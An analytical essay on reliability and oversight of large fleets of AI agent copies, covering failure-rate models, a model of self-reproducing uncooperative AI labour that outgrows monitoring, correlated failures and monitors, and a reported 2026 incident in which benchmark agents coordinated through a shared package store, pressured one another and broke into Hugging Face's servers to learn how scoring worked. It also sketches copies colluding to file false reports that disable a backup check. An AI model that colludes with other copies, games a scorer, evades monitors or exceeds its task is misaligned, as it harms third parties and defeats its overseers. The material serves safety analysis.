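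Reports can even fall while failures rise. The number of reports is q times the failure rate, or λ × (1 + qpNL), which is 2.8 a week with 1,000 copies. If the observed fraction q then fell from 0.2 to 0.05, failures would settle at 44 a week, about three times as many as before, but reports would fall to 2.2. Each failure mode would still produce a first report, but much later.

Everything so far assumes that people eventually recognise every failure mode. Suppose instead that they permanently miss one new mode in a hundred. If two new modes appear each week, about one a year would go uncorrected. After five years, the fleet of 100,000 copies would have about five such modes, which together would cause some 520 failures a week, more than all the other modes combined. That weekly total would keep rising by about 100 each year.

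### When a bigger fleet brings more kinds of failure

The arrival rate λ may depend on N. Adding copies to do more of the same work may introduce few new failure modes, but adding them to take on new customers and new types of work could raise λ in proportion to N. Many of those new modes, however, would affect only the copies that do one type of work.

| Assumption about new failure modes | Failures a week with 1,000 copies | Failures a week with 100,000 copies |
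|---|---|---|
| Two a week, whatever the size of the fleet | 14 | 410 |
| Ten times as many in the larger fleet | 14 | 4,100 |
| A hundred times as many, each affecting every copy | 14 | 41,000 |
| A hundred times as many, each affecting only 1,000 copies | 14 | 1,400 |

In the last row, the fleet behaves like a hundred separate fleets of 1,000 copies, and the failure rate per copy stays the same. In the row above it, the total number of failures grows almost with the square of N, so each copy fails about 29 times as often as in the small fleet. An operator can find out which case is closer to its own by checking how many kinds of work each new failure mode has appeared in.

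### When repairs fall behind

If people find 12 failure modes a week and developers can correct only ten, then after a year the fleet has 104 known but unfixed failure modes. If each causes one failure a week per 1,000 copies, together they cause 104 failures a week among 1,000 copies and 10,400 among 100,000. If the developers work through the list in order, a newly found mode waits more than ten weeks before anyone starts on it. The correction delay L therefore keeps growing rather than staying fixed.

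Developers can limit the damage by correcting the worst failure modes first, which leaves mostly rare or harmless ones uncorrected. They can also correct several in one round of retraining, although each still needs its own diagnosis and tests. Neither approach helps for long if uncorrected serious failures keep accumulating.

Repairs create some of the extra work. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) describes software models with "imperfect debugging", in which a repair may fail or introduce a new fault. Suppose one correction in ten fails and another one in ten adds a new failure mode. Each failure then needs 1/(1 − 0.2), or 1.25, corrections on average, because some of the extra corrections also go wrong. Eight new failures a week from other sources would fully occupy a team that can make ten corrections a week. If a quarter of corrections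 went wrong, the team would fall behind because it would need to make about 10.7 a week.

Even a team that keeps up on average can have a long backlog if it has little spare capacity, because new failure modes come in bunches. In the simplest queueing model, where both arrivals and repair times are random, a team that can correct ten failure modes a week has an average of nine uncorrected failure modes when nine arrive each week, and 99 when 9.9 arrive.

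### AI that helps to build its successor

In this small model, one failure doesn't make the next more likely. That may not hold at a company whose copies help to build the next version, because a copy that spoils a safety test or tampers with training data could pass its faults on to that version. EleutherAI modelled this possibility in 2026 and presented the result as a proof of concept for a system that would warn of a loss of control.

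EleutherAI divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into two parts. Uncooperative labour is behaviour that a sufficiently thorough later audit would flag and that tends to make successors behave the same way. Cooperative labour is the rest, which tends to produce cooperative successors. The division applies to tasks, so a model that misbehaves in 5 per cent of its tasks contributes to both parts. The main quantities, with some of EleutherAI's symbols changed to avoid a clash with those used here, are:

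- u, the uncooperative share of AI labour
- h, the amount of human labour for each unit of AI labour
- k, the "leakage", or the fraction of well-meant work that accidentally produces uncooperative behaviour
- r, how well uncooperative labour reproduces itself compared with cooperative labour
- f, the fraction of uncooperative behaviour that developers have both observed and fixed

At any moment, people and AI together produce new uncooperative labour at a rate of

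(1 − f) × (k(1 − u + h) + ru)

The terms in the second bracket are accidents by people and cooperative AI, and uncooperative labour reproducing itself. Corrections then stop a fraction f of both. If v is the uncooperative share of everything newly produced, the share in the whole pool moves towards it:

u′ = 1.75 × (v − u)

The number 1.75 reflects how quickly new versions replace old ones. The model measures progress by the growth of AI labour, not calendar time, so u′ means the change in u as AI labour grows. The stages are therefore the same whether growth is fast or slow, as long as monitoring and repair keep the same pace relative to growth.

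The fixed fraction f depends on monitoring, evasion and how quickly developers fix known problems. People and cooperative AI build up monitoring, while uncooperative AI builds up ways to evade it. Evasion also grows unintentionally, because larger and more automated systems are harder to watch. The observed fraction is q = m/(m + e), where m is monitoring and e is evasion. If developers fix known problems at a rate ρ and the list of known problems is stable, the fixed share of them is ρ/(1 + ρ), so f = qρ/(1 + ρ).

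### How EleutherAI chose its numbers

EleutherAI estimated the fix rate from the audit scores in five recent Anthropic system cards. It compared models within each card to see how quickly the kinds of misbehaviour that the audit can detect declined in newer models, and found a half-life of about four months. EleutherAI assumed that AI labour doubles every five months, and dividing five months by the unrounded half-life gave ρ ≈ 1.27.

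A half-life of four months means a known misbehaviour lasts about 25 weeks on average. If the correction delay were 25 weeks instead of two, the earlier fleet of 100,000 copies would produce about 5,000 failures a week, up from 410. But the audits rate broad tendencies across generations of models, and a company can often correct a narrow fault much sooner. The scores would also improve if newer models had only become better at recognising the audit.

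EleutherAI took 2.5 per cent as the observed rate of misbehaviour, based partly on OpenAI's monitoring of deception in ordinary use. Its guess of 0.5 for the observed fraction makes the true share 5 per cent. It assumed that this share is currently stable and calculated that leakage must therefore be about 6.2 per cent. It set r to 1, which gives uncooperative labour no advantage or disadvantage in reproducing itself, and assumed that each unit of that labour is twice as productive at evasion as a unit of cooperative labour is at monitoring.

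With these numbers in the equations, EleutherAI starts with five units of human labour for each unit of AI labour. Leakage produces 0.062 × (0.95 + 5), or about 0.37 units of uncooperative labour, and existing uncooperative labour reproduces another 0.05. Corrections stop 28 per cent of this, leaving about 0.30 units out of 5.9, or 5 per cent, almost all of it from accidents.

### Why the uncooperative share rises to 25 per cent

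As AI takes over the work, human labour becomes a negligible part of the total, and h falls towards zero. Leakage from AI replaces leakage from people, so total leakage hardly changes. But uncooperative labour also reproduces itself. This effect was tiny compared with five units of human work, which no longer dilute it. The uncooperative share rises and produces more evasion, which lowers the fraction of failures that get fixed and lets the share rise further.

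With EleutherAI's central estimates, the failing share of AI labour settles at about 25 per cent. Of every 100 units of labour, the 25 failing units reproduce themselves and the other 75 produce nearly five more failing units. Corrections stop about 19 per cent of these roughly 30 units, leaving 24. Some corrections, such as blocking an output, also discard work, so the total falls to 96 units and the failing share remains 25 per cent.

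EleutherAI treats an uncooperative share of AI labour above 10 per cent as high risk. On the central path, AI labour equals human labour after about a year, and the uncooperative share passes 10 per cent about 1.4 years later. Nothing special happens at either point. In the long run, the uncooperative share reaches the same level even if, at first, people leak less or a smaller share of the AI labour is uncooperative.

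Any one of these changes would keep the share below 10 per cent:

| Change from EleutherAI's central estimate | Size needed |
|---|---|
| More monitoring | About 3 times as much |
| Faster fixing of known misbehaviour | About 6 times as fast |
| Less leakage from AI labour | About half |
| Weaker reproduction of uncooperative labour (r) | Below 0.7 |

Faster fixing has limited value because developers can fix only what they have observed. At the central fix rate, they have fixed 56 per cent of known misbehaviour at any given time, and at six times that rate the figure would be 88 per cent. Even if they fixed all known misbehaviour immediately, the uncooperative share would settle at about 8 per cent.

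This seems to contradict the small model, in which faster correction was by far the best investment for a large fleet. The results differ because, in the small model, every failure mode is equally likely to be discovered each time it causes a failure, so people soon discover them all in a large fleet. In EleutherAI's model, some misbehaviour stays outside the monitoring however often it happens, and growth keeps adding more. An operator who finds that newly discovered failure modes had already caused hundreds of failures should take EleutherAI's assumption seriously and invest in monitoring. If people usually notice new modes within the first few failures, faster correction is the better investment.

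### Whether observed misbehaviour gives a warning

EleutherAI also ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In 35 per cent of these runs, the uncooperative share stayed below 10 per cent in the long run. EleutherAI then asked whether observed misbehaviour could predict which runs would end well.

| When the reading takes place | Futures that end well if observed misbehaviour is at or below today's 2.5% | Futures that end well if it is above 2.5% |
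|---|---|---|
| AI labour equals human labour | 60% | 29% |
| AI labour is five times human labour | 79% | 22% |

The warning works because new uncooperative labour has to do some work before it can make itself harder to observe, and until then it shows up in the figures. But a company that saw observed misbehaviour rise when AI labour equalled human labour would learn little, because the chance of a good ending would fall only from 35 to 29 per cent. These percentages imply that only about a fifth of the sampled futures give the reassuring result at that point, and that about two thirds of the futures that end well give the worrying one.

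A low rate of observed misbehaviour doesn't rule out a bad outcome either. For every good future in the sample, there was a bad one whose rate stayed within two percentage points of the good one's indefinitely. Sudden changes are easier to see. EleutherAI tried to reproduce *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which one new model turns against its developers, by abruptly raising leakage to 90 per cent. Observed misbehaviour then rose sharply before evasion caught up. By then, holding the uncooperative share to just over 10 per cent took 30 times the monitoring and 30 times the fix rate.

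### How much weight the model can bear

EleutherAI says that several of its most important numbers rest on weak proxies and broad theoretical arguments. The weakest assumption is probably that all present misbehaviour reproduces itself. EleutherAI knows this isn't true today, but assumed it because it expects misbehaviour to become better at spreading. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself, the uncooperative share settles at about 1.5 per cent, and the danger largely disappears. *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, EleutherAI's simplified account of the model, says the most important thing to understand is how the fraction that reproduces itself will change.

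The 35 per cent figure depends on the ranges of values that EleutherAI sampled, which lean towards bad endings. The central estimate for r is 1, but the sampled values are spread evenly from 0.85 to 1.35, so uncooperative labour has an advantage in seven out of ten sampled futures. Another 18 per cent of the samples use leakage of at least 22 per cent, more than three times the central estimate. I would read the 35 per cent as showing that both endings are possible under these assumptions, not as a forecast.

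The model also leaves out things that could make the outcome better or worse. Nobody responds to rising misbehaviour by slowing down or spending more on safety. Corrections are assumed never to hit cooperative work by mistake, so the model understates the harm they do. Uncooperative labour's ability to reproduce itself stays constant, though in reality it might jump when somebody discovers a new way to poison training data. When EleutherAI let leakage and reproduction vary over time, the share of futures that ended well fell from 35 per cent to between 20 and 29 per cent.

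The model's equations make some of these weaknesses easy to find, because anyone who disagrees with a number can change it, but they do not make the numbers more reliable. The threefold increase in monitoring is much less certain than the need to observe misbehaviour before fixing it or the advice to prepare for a quick response.

The small model is usually the better guide for an operator whose copies only tidy databases, because those copies don't help build their successors. This no longer holds if developers train on the copies' past work, or if the copies can write notes that later copies read.

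### Signs that an operator is losing the race

The operator needs separate measurements to tell whether new failures are appearing faster, being observed less often, or being fixed slowly. The following measurements can all come from the fleet's own records and tests.

| Measurement | Warning sign | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes still uncorrected, and how long they have waited | Both increase for several weeks | Developers can't keep up with repairs |
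| New failure modes found each week while the version and the work stay the same | No decline after several weeks | Copies are acquiring new faults, or reviewers are slow to find old ones |
| Failures a mode had already caused, according to the logs, when someone first noticed it | The number increases | People are noticing a smaller share of failures |
| Planted failures that reviewers catch | The share falls | The monitoring no longer suits the copies' work |
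| Corrections that fail or cause another fault | The share increases | Repairs are using up the capacity for repairs |
| Long-running and fresh copies in the same situation | Long-running copies fail more often | Memory or learning has changed their behaviour |
| Origins of new failure modes | Some come from notes, code or training data that earlier copies produced | Misbehaviour has begun to reproduce itself |

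An operator should compare these figures between periods when the fleet did similar work, because a new customer or version will bring a burst of failure modes even in a healthy fleet. That burst should fade within weeks. Bursts are more worrying if each one starts before the team has dealt with the last.

The table also helps the operator avoid spending money in the wrong place. If the list of uncorrected failure modes is growing, more reviewers will mostly add entries to it sooner, and the operator would do better to hold back new versions and new work until the developers have caught up. If the list is short but each new entry has already caused hundreds of failures, the problem is probably that failures are noticed too late, not that developers are slow to fix them.

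Evidence that misbehaviour reproduces itself deserves a response, even from a single case. Suppose a copy writes in a note that its monitor ignores deletions made at night, and copies in the next version act on it. The failure count might barely change that week, but the operator would now know that faults can spread in the way EleutherAI's pessimistic result depends on.

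## When all copies share the same fault

Both the rule of three and Bishop and Bloomfield's bound assume that copies fail independently, meaning that one copy's failure doesn't make another's more likely that day. Copies of one model often break this assumption because they share the same weights, which give them the same chance of failing in the same situation. If one copy has a 95 per cent chance of deleting a table when it meets an unfamiliar date format, so does every other copy that meets it.

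Suppose a popular accounting program switches to that format on 1 January, and a thousand copies, each working for a different customer, read the new files that morning. About 950 of them delete a table. Each would have done the same if it had been running alone. This is correlated failure, in which several copies fail from a shared cause. Coordination, in which copies adjust their behaviour to one another, is a separate problem.

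Copies that share a fault can also fail at different times. In the earlier database fleet, every copy tended to delete tables that looked unused, but the copies came across such tables on different days. The whole fleet fails at once only when something triggers the fault in many copies together, such as a date, a change to a tool they all use, or a new line in their shared instructions.

### Two fleets with the same average

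Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 copies, and each copy fails on 0.1 per cent of days. The copies in the first fleet fail independently, while a shared trigger makes all the copies in the second fail on the same days.

| | Independent failures | Shared trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a day in the fleet | 1 | 1 |
| Days without a failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Chance that a 30-day trial shows no failure | Practically zero | 97% |
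| Likely number of failures on the worst day in ten years | About 6 | 1,000 |
| Chance that three particular copies fail on the same day | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 |

If people notice a fifth of all failures, they will notice one in the independent fleet after about five days, and the developers can start on a correction. In the fleet with the shared trigger, nothing goes wrong for nearly three years on average, and then all 1,000 copies fail in a day. People notice about 200 of those failures, but too late for a correction to prevent the others.

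A shared update therefore protects a fleet less than it seemed to, because N failures, rather than about 1/q, happen before anyone can respond.

The harm can also grow faster than the number of failures. An engineer who needs an hour to restore a table can keep up with one deletion a day, but would need about six months to restore a thousand tables. If three copies each look after one of a company's three backups, a shared trigger makes the company a million times more likely to lose all three on the same day.

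Bishop and Bloomfield's argument gives a much higher bound for such a failure mode. People will notice almost every occurrence of the trigger in a large fleet, but extra copies don't make it occur sooner. After t days, the worst case is a trigger expected to occur once in that time, which contributes up to N/(et) failures a day on average in a fleet of N copies. For 1,000 copies after 30 days, that is up to 12 failures a day, arriving in batches of 1,000. For 100,000 copies, the bound is more than 1,200 a day. The 100 ordinary failure modes in the earlier example contributed at most 2.5 between them, whatever the size of the fleet.

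### How much evidence 1,000 copies provide

Let r be the correlation between the failures of two copies, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation of what this does to an average. Count each copy's day as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, which has a variance of p(1 − p). The average over N copies combines N of these variances with N(N − 1) covariances of r × p(1 − p) each, so its variance is

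p(1 − p) × (1 + (N − 1)r)/N

The average over n independent copies has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent copies:

n = N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

With N = 1,000 and r = 0.01, n is about 91. Adding more copies cannot raise n above 1/r, which is 100 here.

| Correlation (r) | 10 copies are worth | 1,000 copies are worth | 100,000 copies are worth | Upper limit (1/r) |
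|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 500 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 | 99.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |

If 1,000 independent copies run for a month without a failure, they give 30,000 copy-days, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.01 per cent a day. If the copies share faults and provide only as much evidence as 91 independent ones, the limit rises to about 0.11 per cent.

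Even this can be too reassuring, because r is an average over pairs of copies and doesn't show how many can fail at once. In a fleet of 100 groups of ten copies, where each group always fails together but independently of the others, r is about 0.01. It is also about 0.01 in a fleet of 1,000 copies that has ten independent failures a day and, once in 27 years, a day on which every copy fails. The operator can learn a fair amount about the groups of ten from a clean month, but almost nothing about the trigger that affects every copy. To be 95 per cent confident that such a trigger occurs on fewer than 0.1 per cent of days, the operator would need 3,000 clean days, or more than eight years, whatever the size of the fleet.

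An operator can estimate r from the daily failure counts. When failures are rare and independent, the variance of the count is about equal to its mean. If 1,000 copies average ten failures a day and the variance is 110, the ratio of 11 equals 1 + 999r, so r is about 0.01. Differences in daily workload also raise the variance, so the operator should compare days with similar workloads. A trigger that hasn't occurred yet won't show up in the counts. To look for one, developers can put 100 fresh copies into each of many unusual situations. If one copy in 100 fails, chance plays a large part, and most copies that meet the situation together won't fail. If 95 fail, the situation could make most of the fleet fail at once.

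### Correlated infractions in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) use "infraction" for behaviour that violates a property the argument depends on, such as following the developers' rules. They doubt anyone can show that every copy in a large population will always behave, because rare inputs that testing missed will come up in use. They would rather developers build systems in which several models must commit infractions together before anything serious happens. For example, an agent is safer when its actions pass through two independent monitors, because one can catch what the other misses.

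When infractions are uncorrelated, developers can measure their rate and argue that too few will coincide to be dangerous. If they widen the deployment in stages, they should see the rate rising before it becomes a threat. But correlated infractions may be catastrophic without warning, so developers have to list the possible common causes and show that each is unlikely. Clymer and colleagues name similar mistakes learned from similar training data, a trick that gets past every monitor, a malicious prompt that disables several models at once, a trigger planted in training, and models that behave well only until they see a chance to misbehave successfully.

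They rate this kind of argument as moderately strong at most, partly because nobody can be sure the list of causes is complete. They also deliberately leave out one cause, an ordinary input that affects all the models in the same way because their weights are correlated. They expect developers to rule it out easily by training the models to behave differently. Developers can't do this with copies that have the same weights, so this cause belongs near the top of the list in the safety case for a fleet.

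Shared triggers also weaken a developer's ability to respond. Clymer and colleagues consider a policy of withdrawing all the AI systems as soon as monitoring catches one attempting something catastrophic. Suppose each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, and monitoring catches the rest. If the attempts come one at a time, the first either succeeds or gets every copy withdrawn, so the chance of a success is 10 per cent however many copies are running. If a shared trigger leads 20 copies to try at the same time, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 per cent.

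### Programs written by different people

Engineers once hoped to make software very reliable by having separate teams write the same program, running all the versions together and accepting the majority's answer. This works extremely well if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Once a program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted version.

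Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right output in more than 99.9 per cent of tests. If the programs had failed independently, at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 126 tests. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of those, eight programs failed. Students who had never discussed the task made the same mistakes, and some of these mistakes appeared at both universities. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when precision is limited.

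Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Their result means that engineers can't calculate the reliability of a multi-version system by multiplying failure rates, which assumes that the versions fail independently. They caution that they tested only one fairly small program, and that their result doesn't make multiple versions useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, because the joint failures that would disprove it are too rare to observe in a practical amount of time.

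*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the test with AI coding agents. Five agent systems running 23 models wrote programs in three languages from the original specification. Forty-eight programs passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many had calculated the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs from different agent systems failed on exactly the same inputs. Taking the majority answer of three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, so running different models side by side can be worthwhile even when they don't fail independently.

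### Different models, same wrong answers

Language models from different companies also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers, so improving accuracy may not make models' errors more independent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Flawed questions explain some of this agreement, and *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes models agreeing on a supposedly wrong answer for this reason.

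Several studies have applied the effective-number formula to panels of models that judge other models' work. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested ten openly available models, and *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judges made by combining models and prompts.

| Study | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Worth this many independent judges |
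|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with the 99.99 per cent expected if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so using another company's model helps somewhat. The effective numbers are only approximate for judges with different error rates because, according to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), the formula describes the average of the raw errors exactly only when those errors have equal variances.

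These judges all answered the same questions, so their correlations don't give r for a fleet whose copies do different work. The correlations are much more relevant to monitors that check the same action. Suppose two monitors each miss 20 per cent of failures. If their errors are independent, 4 per cent of failures get past both. With Kohli's correlation of 0.39, about 10 per cent do. If the monitors always make the same errors, the figure stays at 20 per cent, because the second monitor catches nothing that the first misses.

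A monitor can also share a fault with the copy it watches. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* that supervising models built like the agents they monitor can inherit the same biases and fail along with them. If the same misunderstanding leads a copy to delete a table and its monitor to approve the deletion, the observed fraction q for that failure mode may be close to zero, even if the monitor catches most planted failures.

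### Safety techniques with the same weak points

Developers often combine several safety techniques in the hope that one will work where another fails. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate how much this depends on the techniques failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10 per cent of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they always failed under the same conditions.

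Dung and Mai examined seven techniques and judged which of seven conditions could cause each one to fail. Three of the techniques fit easily into current training: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with an AI doing the rating, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. These three share almost all their weak points. They could all fail if tasks are as hard to judge as to do, if a model starts deceiving its developers early in training, or if good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations. They could also fail if a model's abilities advance too far or too suddenly, or if narrow training makes it misbehave much more widely.

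A second round of safety training may therefore leave every copy in a fleet with the weakness that the first round missed. Dung and Mai found that some other techniques differ more in their weaknesses. For example, they think debate could expose early deception, while methods that change a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty avoid several of debate's weaknesses. They call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on judgement rather than measurement. The number of shared weak points is also not a probability of failure, because two techniques with the same five weak points may be unlikely to fail if the conditions that would cause failure are unlikely.

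### Advantages of identical copies

A shared update reaches every copy, including those that haven't yet encountered the trigger. If one customer receives the accounting program's new date format a week early and reports a deleted table, the developers may be able to update the other 999 customers' copies before the format reaches them. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to respond to serious incidents in a similar way. If one copy competently tried to smuggle out its weights, developers would probably put all similar systems under closer scrutiny.

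Identical copies are also easier to study. Developers can recreate a failure in fresh copies as often as they like, and whatever they learn about the weights applies to every copy. If the 1,000 copies ran ten different models, each with its own 100 failure modes, developers would have ten sets of faults to find, with only 100 copies exposing each set. The bound on ordinary failures after 30 days would rise from 2.5 a day to 25. But if the ten models really did have different faults, a shared trigger would affect only 100 copies at a time.

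Whether a uniform fleet is the better choice depends on what the copies can damage. It usually is when people can undo the copies' mistakes, because developers find ordinary faults sooner and correct each one only once. But if the copies can take actions that nobody can undo, the worst case matters more than the average, and in a uniform fleet's worst case every copy fails at once. This may happen even after a correction, because an update sent to all the copies can give them the same new fault.

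## When copies coordinate

Copies coordinate when what one does depends on what the others do, or on what it expects them to do. They can exchange messages, leave information in files or memory that other copies read, or reason so much alike that each predicts what the others will do. A thousand copies with the same fault can all delete a table on the same morning without coordinating, if none of them takes account of the others.

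Suppose the copies that tidy databases must run a slow backup check before every job. To deal with outages, the company's software switches the check off if 500 copies report within the same hour that it is broken. The copies would finish their work sooner without the check. They could agree in messages to send false reports at midnight. One copy could leave a note in their shared memory saying that reporting the check as broken gets it switched off, and others could read the note and send false reports too. Or each copy could work out alone that 500 reports are needed, and guess that the others would also choose midnight.

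### What coordination does to correction

The estimates in earlier sections treat the failures people notice as a sample of all failures. Coordinating copies can make this a very poor sample. If the copies divide up the work, people may catch the ones that take the risks and never see the ones that plan. If a caught copy tells the others what gave it away, they can avoid the same mistake, and the observed fraction q falls each time monitoring catches a copy.

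Messages also let copies spread a discovery as quickly as developers can spread a correction. Suppose each copy has a 0.1 per cent chance per day of finding a particular weakness in the company's systems. In a fleet of 1,000, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one copy finds it on a given day. When that happens, usually only one or two copies have found it, but they can message the others so that all 1,000 can use it.

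If several copies share a plan and developers correct only the copy they caught, the others still have the plan. A shared update reaches every copy, but the plan may be stored outside the weights, such as on a message board or in a memory file, where the new version can still read it.

| How copies coordinate | What people can observe | What remains after developers correct one copy | What remains after a shared update |
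|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | The messages, if someone records them | The other participants and their plan | Old messages that the new version can read |
| Shared files or memory | Entries that may look like ordinary work | The entries, and the copies that read them | The entries |
| Similar reasoning | The copies' actions and any reasoning they write down | All the other copies, which reason the same way | Nothing, if training has changed the reasoning |

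### Acts that need many copies

Some acts are possible only if enough copies take part. In the example, at least 500 copies must send a false report. Suppose 60 per cent of copies are willing to, and each copy's willingness is independent of the others'.

| Copies (N) | Willing copies on average | Chance that at least 500 are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 0 |
| 750 | 450 | 0.01% |
| 800 | 480 | 8% |
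| 850 | 510 | 77% |
| 900 | 540 | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 600 | More than 99.9999% |

With 100 copies, the check would stay on even if every copy sent a false report. A century without an incident in that fleet would therefore be no evidence of what 1,000 copies would do. The rule of three doesn't help because it assumes that the failure could have happened in every trial. There may also be no failed attempts to learn from, because a copy that understands how the check gets switched off has no reason to send a false report while the fleet is too small.

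The danger also arrives suddenly. An operator who adds 50 copies a month would go from 750 to 900 in three months, and the act would go from almost impossible to almost certainly possible. Whether it happened would then depend on the willing copies choosing the same hour.

Growth can also cancel out a good correction. If retraining reduces the willing share from 60 to 6 per cent, a fleet of 1,000 goes from about 600 willing copies to about 60, and the check is safe. If the fleet then grows to 10,000, it has about 600 willing copies again. The reduction still helps with failures that one copy can cause alone, because it keeps their total number where it was before, but it may be worth nothing against an act that needs a threshold number of willing copies.

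If a shared trigger instead has a 60 per cent chance of making every copy willing, and otherwise makes none willing, any fleet of 500 or more has a 60 per cent chance of being able to act, while a fleet of 100 still cannot act.

A small fleet can still be useful if developers measure willingness directly. They could show 100 fresh copies, one at a time, a made-up message board on which 499 others have agreed to send the report. If about 60 join in, the developers can take that as a warning and estimate that about 60% of copies would do the same, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. But they have to think of the act first and include the other participants in the test, because a copy may do things in a group that it wouldn't do alone.

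### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of how the agents behaved. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the messages.

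From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work in isolation. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and METR estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs can't be broken into as intended.

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

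The agents seemed to be aiming for a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the hidden code for any task, and submitting it would have been enough to pass. But they had read a paper about the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI's scorer didn't do this, but hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scoring worked.

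METR had AI agents classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons. The investigators didn't have time to inspect the results in detail.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
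| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

A few agents had a great deal of influence. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget, and this second agent became the main coordinator. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work from it, either directly or through others. The agents also developed conventions for pausing or vetoing one another's actions. After one agent accidentally posted in another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

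Some experiments were likely to make the agent that ran them fail its own task. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes pressed them hard. When one agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off, another told it that it had no score left to lose, that the result would save hundreds, and that it should keep its word. The first agent seems to have gone ahead. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in these experiments, so anyone who looked only at visibly failed runs would have found many volunteers but missed the coordinator.

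Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, participation in the attack among agents already on the board rose from about 20 to over 90 per cent. One agent noted that the break-in was outside its task, but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." If copies become more willing to take part as more of them join, tests on isolated copies will underestimate that willingness.

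At least one agent declined to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another carried on but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, a second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first complied. These decisions changed some details of the attack, but it didn't depend on every agent taking part.

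OpenAI had removed one message board before the attack. On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage in the package store, and two days later OpenAI replaced the store, which erased all the messages. Experiments restarted on 7 July, and by the following afternoon new agents were communicating again. They still had a shared store, impossible tasks and a tendency to look for help. The attack faded after a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

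### What the investigators could not establish

Under its agreement with OpenAI, METR did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain much of the behaviour, but this was also outside the investigation. METR had no access to the research model responsible for most of the activity, so it couldn't run the model again in similar situations.

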